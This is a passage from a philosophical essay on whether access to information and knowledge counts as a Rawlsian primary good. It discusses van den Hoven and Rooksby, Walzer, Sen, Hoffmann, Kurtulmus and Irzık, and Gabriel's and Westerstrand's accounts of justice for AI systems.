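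A Rawlsian can answer that the numbers measure the wrong thing. Suppose the value of access to the databases depends entirely on a person's share of the total. The worst-off person has a sixth of the total in the first distribution, four fifteenths in the second and a third in the last. Applied to these values, the difference principle favours the equal distribution after all. So the principle can handle positional information if someone can work out what the information is worth to each person. That is much harder than counting subscriptions, but it is often unnecessary because plenty of information is barely positional. For example, the rules on carer's allowance are just as useful to a family when the neighbours know them too.

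FuturICT's proposed access rules fit badly with information liberty. Users would have to identify themselves and state their purpose, and the system would record their requests and the answers for later audits. This might deter misuse of powerful forecasts, such as tipping off selected traders about a coming crash. But a man who is having doubts about his religion may not want to put on an official record why he is reading about another one. For ordinary public information, anonymous access would fit the life-planning argument better.

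### Privacy and the spheres of access

Much of the data that would help people plan their lives is about other people. The 2008 chapter allows both privacy protections and intellectual property to limit the liberty of access. In *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data*, another chapter of the same volume, Van den Hoven explains where such limits might lie.

There he draws on the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of life has its own rule for distributing its goods. Medical treatment should go to those who need it, political office to those who win elections, and money to whoever earns it in free exchange. Injustice occurs when people use an advantage in one sphere to gain an advantage in another, for instance by buying votes. To prevent this, a society needs "blocked exchanges".

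Van den Hoven applies the idea to personal data. Most people don't mind if a hospital uses their medical records to treat them, or even others, but they do mind if an employer or a mortgage lender uses the same records to turn them down. He calls this kind of transfer "informational injustice" and thinks the term often describes what is wrong better than "privacy" does. People may object even when they stand to gain. One of his examples is a librarian who recommends a book on low-fat meals because she has seen the reader's cholesterol results.

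This makes some ways of spreading information suspect. Van den Hoven notes that a government can use personal data to alert citizens to benefits they did not know they could claim, and that Scandinavians seem comfortable with this. In the invented example, the agency could find people who are missing out by matching its files with telephone companies' customer lists. This would improve access to information but also move commercial data into the sphere of welfare. Sending a printed leaflet to every household would avoid that conflict.

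The idea of spheres does not determine where one sphere ends and another begins. Van den Hoven makes this criticism of Helen Nissenbaum, who has a similar theory and uses the term "contextual integrity" for respecting such boundaries. He suggests drawing the boundaries case by case, by listing who may do what with which data. In a hospital, for example, the janitor may not print patient records and the nurse may not change laboratory results. Such a list is useful to a software engineer, but it only records where people have decided to draw the boundaries. People still have to argue about whether those decisions were right.

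Walzer's theory is also in tension with Rawls's, because Walzer denied that there could be a useful list of primary goods, on the grounds that "there is no set of basic goods across all moral and material worlds". Van den Hoven uses both philosophers, and the FuturICT paper treats Rawls's theory as a default that Walzer's can refine. This works reasonably well if each theory covers a different kind of information. Rawls's principles can govern access to public information, such as laws and timetables, while the rules of each of Walzer's spheres govern information about particular people. The hard cases fall in between, such as a minister's tax return, which is personal but may help citizens judge how the minister governs.

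### AI literacy as a primary good

*AI Literacy* (2023), a conference paper listed in the University of Johannesburg's research repository, proposes another addition to Rawls's list of primary goods. It argues that citizens need to understand how artificial intelligence works, what it can and cannot do, and how it affects society and politics. Without this understanding, they may be less able to take part in a free and fair society and to pursue their conception of the good. The argument therefore draws on both of Rawls's moral powers, whereas van den Hoven and Rooksby rely mainly on one.

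The paper does not appear to build on Van den Hoven and Rooksby's chapter. Its bibliography omits the chapter but includes a later essay by Hoffmann on Rawls and information technology. The paper also proposes a different kind of good, literacy. Institutions can provide access to information, but literacy is an ability that people have to acquire, so a government can distribute only the teaching. It is also unclear how much technical understanding the moral powers require. If a computer program turns down a claim for benefits, the claimant needs to know that a program made the decision, what it was based on and how to appeal, but she can know all of that without knowing how the program works.

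## Objections to treating information as a good to be distributed

### Equal access and unequal benefit

The gap between having access to information and being able to use it is an instance of an old problem for Rawls. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture from 1979, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same primary goods. A wheelchair user may need far more money than her neighbour to get around the same city. If the two have equal incomes, they are equally well off by Rawls's measure, although she can do much less. Sen thought justice should be about capabilities, meaning what people can do or be with the goods they have.

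The problem may be worse for information than for money. Two tenants with the same internet connection might receive eviction notices and find the same government web page on how to contest them. One reads it in ten minutes and learns that she has two weeks to reply. The other reads slowly, gives up after the second paragraph and loses her flat. Van den Hoven and Rooksby grant on page 391 of their chapter that people's cognitive abilities are unequal.

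Rawls answered Sen that citizens need a public standard for comparing their claims. An official can check whether a household has a connection or a school has a teacher. To compare capabilities, the official would have to judge what each person could do with these things, which is more intrusive and easier to dispute. Rawls also assumed that everyone has at least a minimum degree of the moral powers and the other abilities needed for social cooperation. He left differences above that minimum to fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle. If illness or an accident puts someone below the minimum, the legislature can decide what to provide once it knows how common the condition is and what treatment costs.

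Education fits into this answer fairly easily. The second tenant could claim a place in an adult literacy class, and a government can count places. But a tenant with an intellectual disability may never be able to follow the page, even after classes, though she might manage with a plain-language version or an adviser on the telephone. A Rawlsian can treat these as goods too and require the state to provide them. Still, the reason to give them to her and not to her neighbour is that she can do less with the ordinary page, which is Sen's point. So even if primary goods are the public measure, deciding which goods to provide requires thinking about capabilities.

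Sen's objection applies less to Van den Hoven and Rooksby than to a theory that counts only connections. They define access as "sufficient to produce knowledge", so the second tenant never had access. But their definition loses some of the simplicity Rawls wanted, because a statistical office would have to test what people understand to find out whether they have access.

Van den Hoven later took up Sen's approach. In 2012 he and the philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken edited *The Capability Approach, Technology and Design*, a collection on what capabilities mean for people who design technology. A designer who thinks about capabilities will ask whether a benefits website works on a cheap phone or for a blind claimant, and not only whether it is online. But van den Hoven had not given up Rawls's approach, since the FuturICT paper, also from 2012, still treats access to information as a primary good.

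### Hoffmann and Google Books

In her dissertation, Hoffmann groups van den Hoven and Rooksby with Duff and Drahos and calls their common approach the "standard account". Her main objection is that it covers who gets information but leaves out how organisations collect, frame and present that information before it reaches anyone.

In *Beyond distributions and primary goods*, Hoffmann (2017) later checked how widespread this approach was. She reviewed more than 150 articles on information and technology that engage with Rawls, then looked more closely at the scholars most committed to his theory. Most of the significant applications concerned unequal distributions of informational goods. She found that these scholars had overlooked how the foundations of Rawls's theory bear on the networked relationships that new technologies make possible. She suggested building on two of Rawls's own ideas,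 the basic structure and the importance of self-respect.

Google Books, for example, looks like a large gain on the standard account, because someone who lives far from a research library can search millions of books. The remaining worries on that account are who can use it and how much of each book copyright allows them to read. Hoffmann also examines the quality of the scans and metadata (catalogue details such as date and subject), the visibility of the index, and Google's view of what makes information valuable.

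Each of these can matter to a reader who already has access. If the catalogue misdates a book from the 1840s, a historian who searches only that decade may never find it. If she cannot see what the index contains, she cannot tell whether an empty result means that nobody wrote about her subject or that nobody scanned the books. A company that values books mainly as a source of answers to queries may be satisfied with a legible snippet, but the people whose literature it is scanning may want whole books, properly described.

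Defenders of the standard account can accommodate part of this objection. A page too blurred to read produces no knowledge, so the reader lacks access to it even by van den Hoven and Rooksby's definition. The same is true of a book she has no way of finding. But if a library files a religious minority's prayer books under "superstition", members of the minority can still find and read them. They have access, but the library has described their religion with contempt, which may well damage the social bases of their self-respect. Fixing this would take a better catalogue rather than a redistribution of access.

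Hoffmann doesn't deny that information is a primary good. She objected to extending Rawls's list by arguing that importance alone does not qualify a good for it, and here she objects that a list of goods leaves things out. Van den Hoven and Rooksby could accept the second objection and keep their conclusion. Van den Hoven had made a similar point in 1995, when he compared the designers of information systems with the designers of tax systems.

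Her approach does make it harder to say when an injustice has occurred. It is comparatively easy to find out how many people are offline, but every large catalogue contains mistakes, and a wrong date is usually not an injustice. Errors seem more troubling if they fall mostly on the books of one group, or if the people affected cannot get them corrected.

### Research that nobody did

Equal access to a well-run library is of little use to someone whose question nobody has investigated. Kurtulmus gives the example of the Physicians' Health Study, a trial with 22,071 subjects, all of them men, which concluded in 1989 that low doses of aspirin reduced the risk of heart disease in people over fifty. A study that included women did not appear until 2005, and it found that, among women, daily aspirin would benefit only those over sixty-five.

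In the years between, a woman of fifty-five could have had a fast connection, a medical degree and free access to every journal, and still not have known whether to take aspirin. She had as much access to the 1989 results as any man, but they only showed how aspirin affected men. Her situation would not violate a principle for distributing existing information, unless the principle also covered what researchers choose to study.

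Kurtulmuş therefore shifts attention from information to the institutions that produce and spread knowledge. He calls them the "epistemic basic structure" and includes science, schools, the media, search engines, libraries, museums, think tanks and some government agencies. He and the philosopher Gürol Irzık had introduced the idea earlier in *Justice in the Distribution of Knowledge*, which first appeared online in 2016. There, they ask how far a person is from knowing the answer to a question that bears on her plans or on the common good. She may be far from it because nobody has done the research, because the results have not reached her, or because she never learned the skills to understand them.

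In his later article, Kurtulmus turns these into three requirements:

1. There must be reliable research that responds to everyone's needs, both as individuals and as citizens.
2. Institutions must disseminate it accurately and in a way that everyone can access.
3. Everyone must receive the education they need to benefit from it.

The requirements depend on one another. If historians have studied only the achievements of the dominant group, equal schooling just means every child learns the same distorted history. Accurate research also doesn't help much if journalists give equal time to both sides of a question that the evidence has settled, as Kurtulmus says many did with climate change.

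He bases his argument that knowledge is a primary good on both moral powers. For the capacity to form and revise a conception of the good, he relies on much the same life-planning argument as van den Hoven and Rooksby. For the sense of justice, he argues that citizens cannot deliberate well about the common good without knowing how others live and what different policies would do. Without this knowledge, a voter who wants to help the worst-off may vote for a minimum wage that harms them, or against one that would help them.

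Free speech does not guarantee that voters know politically relevant facts. Kurtulmuş and Irzık cite a survey in which Americans thought the richest fifth held about 59 per cent of the country's wealth, when the real figure was closer to 84 per cent. In another, 53.3 per cent of people with federally subsidised student loans said they had never used a government social programme. Lack of access probably doesn't explain either result, since the facts were public. However, the surveys do not show whose fault the ignorance was, and some of these people may have had a fair opportunity to learn the facts and not taken it.

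Kurtulmus also argues from the fair value of the political liberties, an argument that does not require knowledge to be a primary good. If researchers and journalists neglect a group, its members must do the research and publicise it themselves before they can make their case, while members of other groups can appeal to what everyone already knows.

### How much of this the chapter leaves out

Kurtulmuş and Irzık think the chapter has "serious shortcomings" because it lacks the idea of an epistemic basic structure. They say that van den Hoven and Rooksby consider only access to "an informative object" and suggest that a society might ensure it by distributing such objects or making them easy to get. Kurtulmuş and Irzık think this covers only part of the dissemination of knowledge. It leaves out the production of knowledge, the reliability of what the media and others disseminate, and people's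 ability to take it in.

The criticism is right about production. Nobody can have access to information that does not exist, and a government that wanted to distribute the results of the missing aspirin study would first have had to pay for the study. Rawls's own theory offers little help here, because he held that justice does not require public funding of science.

The criticism seems too strong about people's ability to take in knowledge, because van den Hoven and Rooksby include understanding in their definition of access and count training among people's basic needs. They could say something similar about reliability, since a newspaper full of falsehoods does not produce knowledge. But the chapter does not explain which institutions must make information reliable and intelligible, and Kurtulmus supplies much of that explanation.

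He also keeps much of the chapter. He works within Rawls's theory, uses the life-planning argument, and limits claims of justice to knowledge that people need for their moral powers. Kurtulmuş and Irzık add two useful limits. Someone who wants to know whether it is raining has no claim on society's institutions, because she can look out of the window. Nor does a factory owner who wants a cheaper way to make a gadget, because she can pay for the research herself and recover the cost.

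Kurtulmuş and Irzık doubt that anyone can state exact conditions for a just distribution of knowledge, partly because it is difficult to compare how much two people know. Kurtulmuş does propose a standard, equal opportunity to acquire the knowledge one needs, with exceptions for efficiency and other demands of justice. But measuring that opportunity requires judging research, the media and schools together. Van den Hoven and Rooksby's narrower question is easier for a ministry to use when deciding where to build a mast, though a medical research council would learn more from Kurtulmuş.

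Another objection is that a state with duties about knowledge will end up deciding what is true. Kurtulmus replies that most of the measures he proposes are incentives, such as funding for neglected research, replication studies and public broadcasting, and that people remain free to ignore the results. In medicine, for example, some funding bodies have required clinical trials to include women. Such a requirement doesn't involve the state deciding what is true, but it does give funders considerable power over what people find out.

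Irzık and Kurtulmuş (2024) have since extended their account in *Distributive epistemic justice in science*, adding a requirement that the organisation of science not help people deliberately create ignorance. Oxford University Press scheduled their book (Kurtulmus and Irzik 2026), which has the same title as their first paper, for publication in September 2026.

### Who has to make the institutions just

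It is a little odd to say that the epistemic basic structure has duties, because a structure cannot act. Specian (2022) challenges Kurtulmus on this point in *Shall Justice Prevail?*. On a charitable reading, the duties belong to the people who design the institutions. But this reading raises a problem of compliance, because Rawls's ideal theory assumes that everyone does their duty, and real designers may not.

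The question is especially pressing for digital systems because private companies design so many of them. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the basic structure consists of "sociotechnical systems", in which people and technology together produce stable practices. Artificial intelligence now influences who gets bail, welfare, housing or a loan. Gabriel argues for applying Rawls's principles to such systems because these systems affect whether many separate decisions add up to a fair society over time, and because they profoundly affect people's chances in life.

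Gabriel then applies the difference principle to design. A system should do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design could, not just leave them slightly better off than before. Suppose a welfare office can choose between two programs for checking claims, one that is faster for the average claimant and one that wrongly rejects fewer of the poorest. Other things being equal, the office should choose the second.

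Gabriel also notes that Rawls thought the full list of basic liberties might depend on a society's technology, and suggests that the list may now need to include a right to privacy. Van den Hoven and Rooksby could use the same passage to support information liberty.

Gabriel is more cautious about search engines. They influence what people believe, so they probably meet the test of profound effects, but it is less clear that a fair society depends on them over time as it does on courts or credit. Gabriel says that even if search engines fall outside the basic structure, they must be compatible with just institutions. Rawls likewise thought that justice restricts how a society may organise the media, though he did not count them as part of the basic structure.

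Westerstrand's *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (2025) extends Gabriel's essay, arguing that companies that provide influential digital systems belong to the basic structure and share responsibility for social justice. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica journalists found that it was more likely to overestimate the risk for black defendants and to underestimate it for white ones. The program's developer replied that it was fair by a different measure. In effect, a private company had chosen the definition of fairness that courts relied on, and defendants could not inspect how the program worked.

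Some philosophers argue that only institutions with the power of legal coercion belong to the basic structure, and that the state should simply regulate companies. Westerstrand points out that Rawls included the family, which makes no laws. This is a good reply to the coercion test, but it doesn't show that companies belong to the basic structure. To argue that they do, Westerstrand relies on the size of their effects, but concedes there is no agreed way to tell when an effect is profound enough.

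Westerstrand also argues that regulation alone will not work, partly because technology companies lobby to weaken it. But a company that lobbies to weaken a law seems unlikely to take on stricter duties voluntarily. Westerstrand answers that justice and profit often go together, citing research that links ethical design with innovation and customer trust, and a Deloitte survey in which 89 per cent of executives said their existing ethical frameworks and governance structures supported innovation. Executives, however, are hardly neutral judges of their own frameworks. Where a profitable business model does conflict with justice, Westerstrand says the company should replace it. That may be the company's duty, but it does not answer Specian's question about compliance.

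The practical proposals are more modest. Companies should first remove violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity from their systems, then look for ways to benefit the least advantaged. They should train staff to recognise effects on society, and meet regulators and citizens in "regulatory sandboxes", which Westerstrand wants to turn from testing programmes into places for public debate. Citizens should take part even if they never use a system, since it can still harm them. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm that officials used to look for childcare-benefit fraud led to false accusations against families who had never used it.

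Neither Gabriel nor Westerstrand engages with van den Hoven and Rooksby's chapter. Gabriel lists van den Hoven in one note among several writers who have defended parts of a similar approach to technology, and recommends Hoffmann's 2017 review in another note. Westerstrand does not cite the chapter, Hoffmann or Kurtulmus. The two lines of work have therefore developed largely apart, although a search engine that hides the rules on carer's allowance would be a problem under both.
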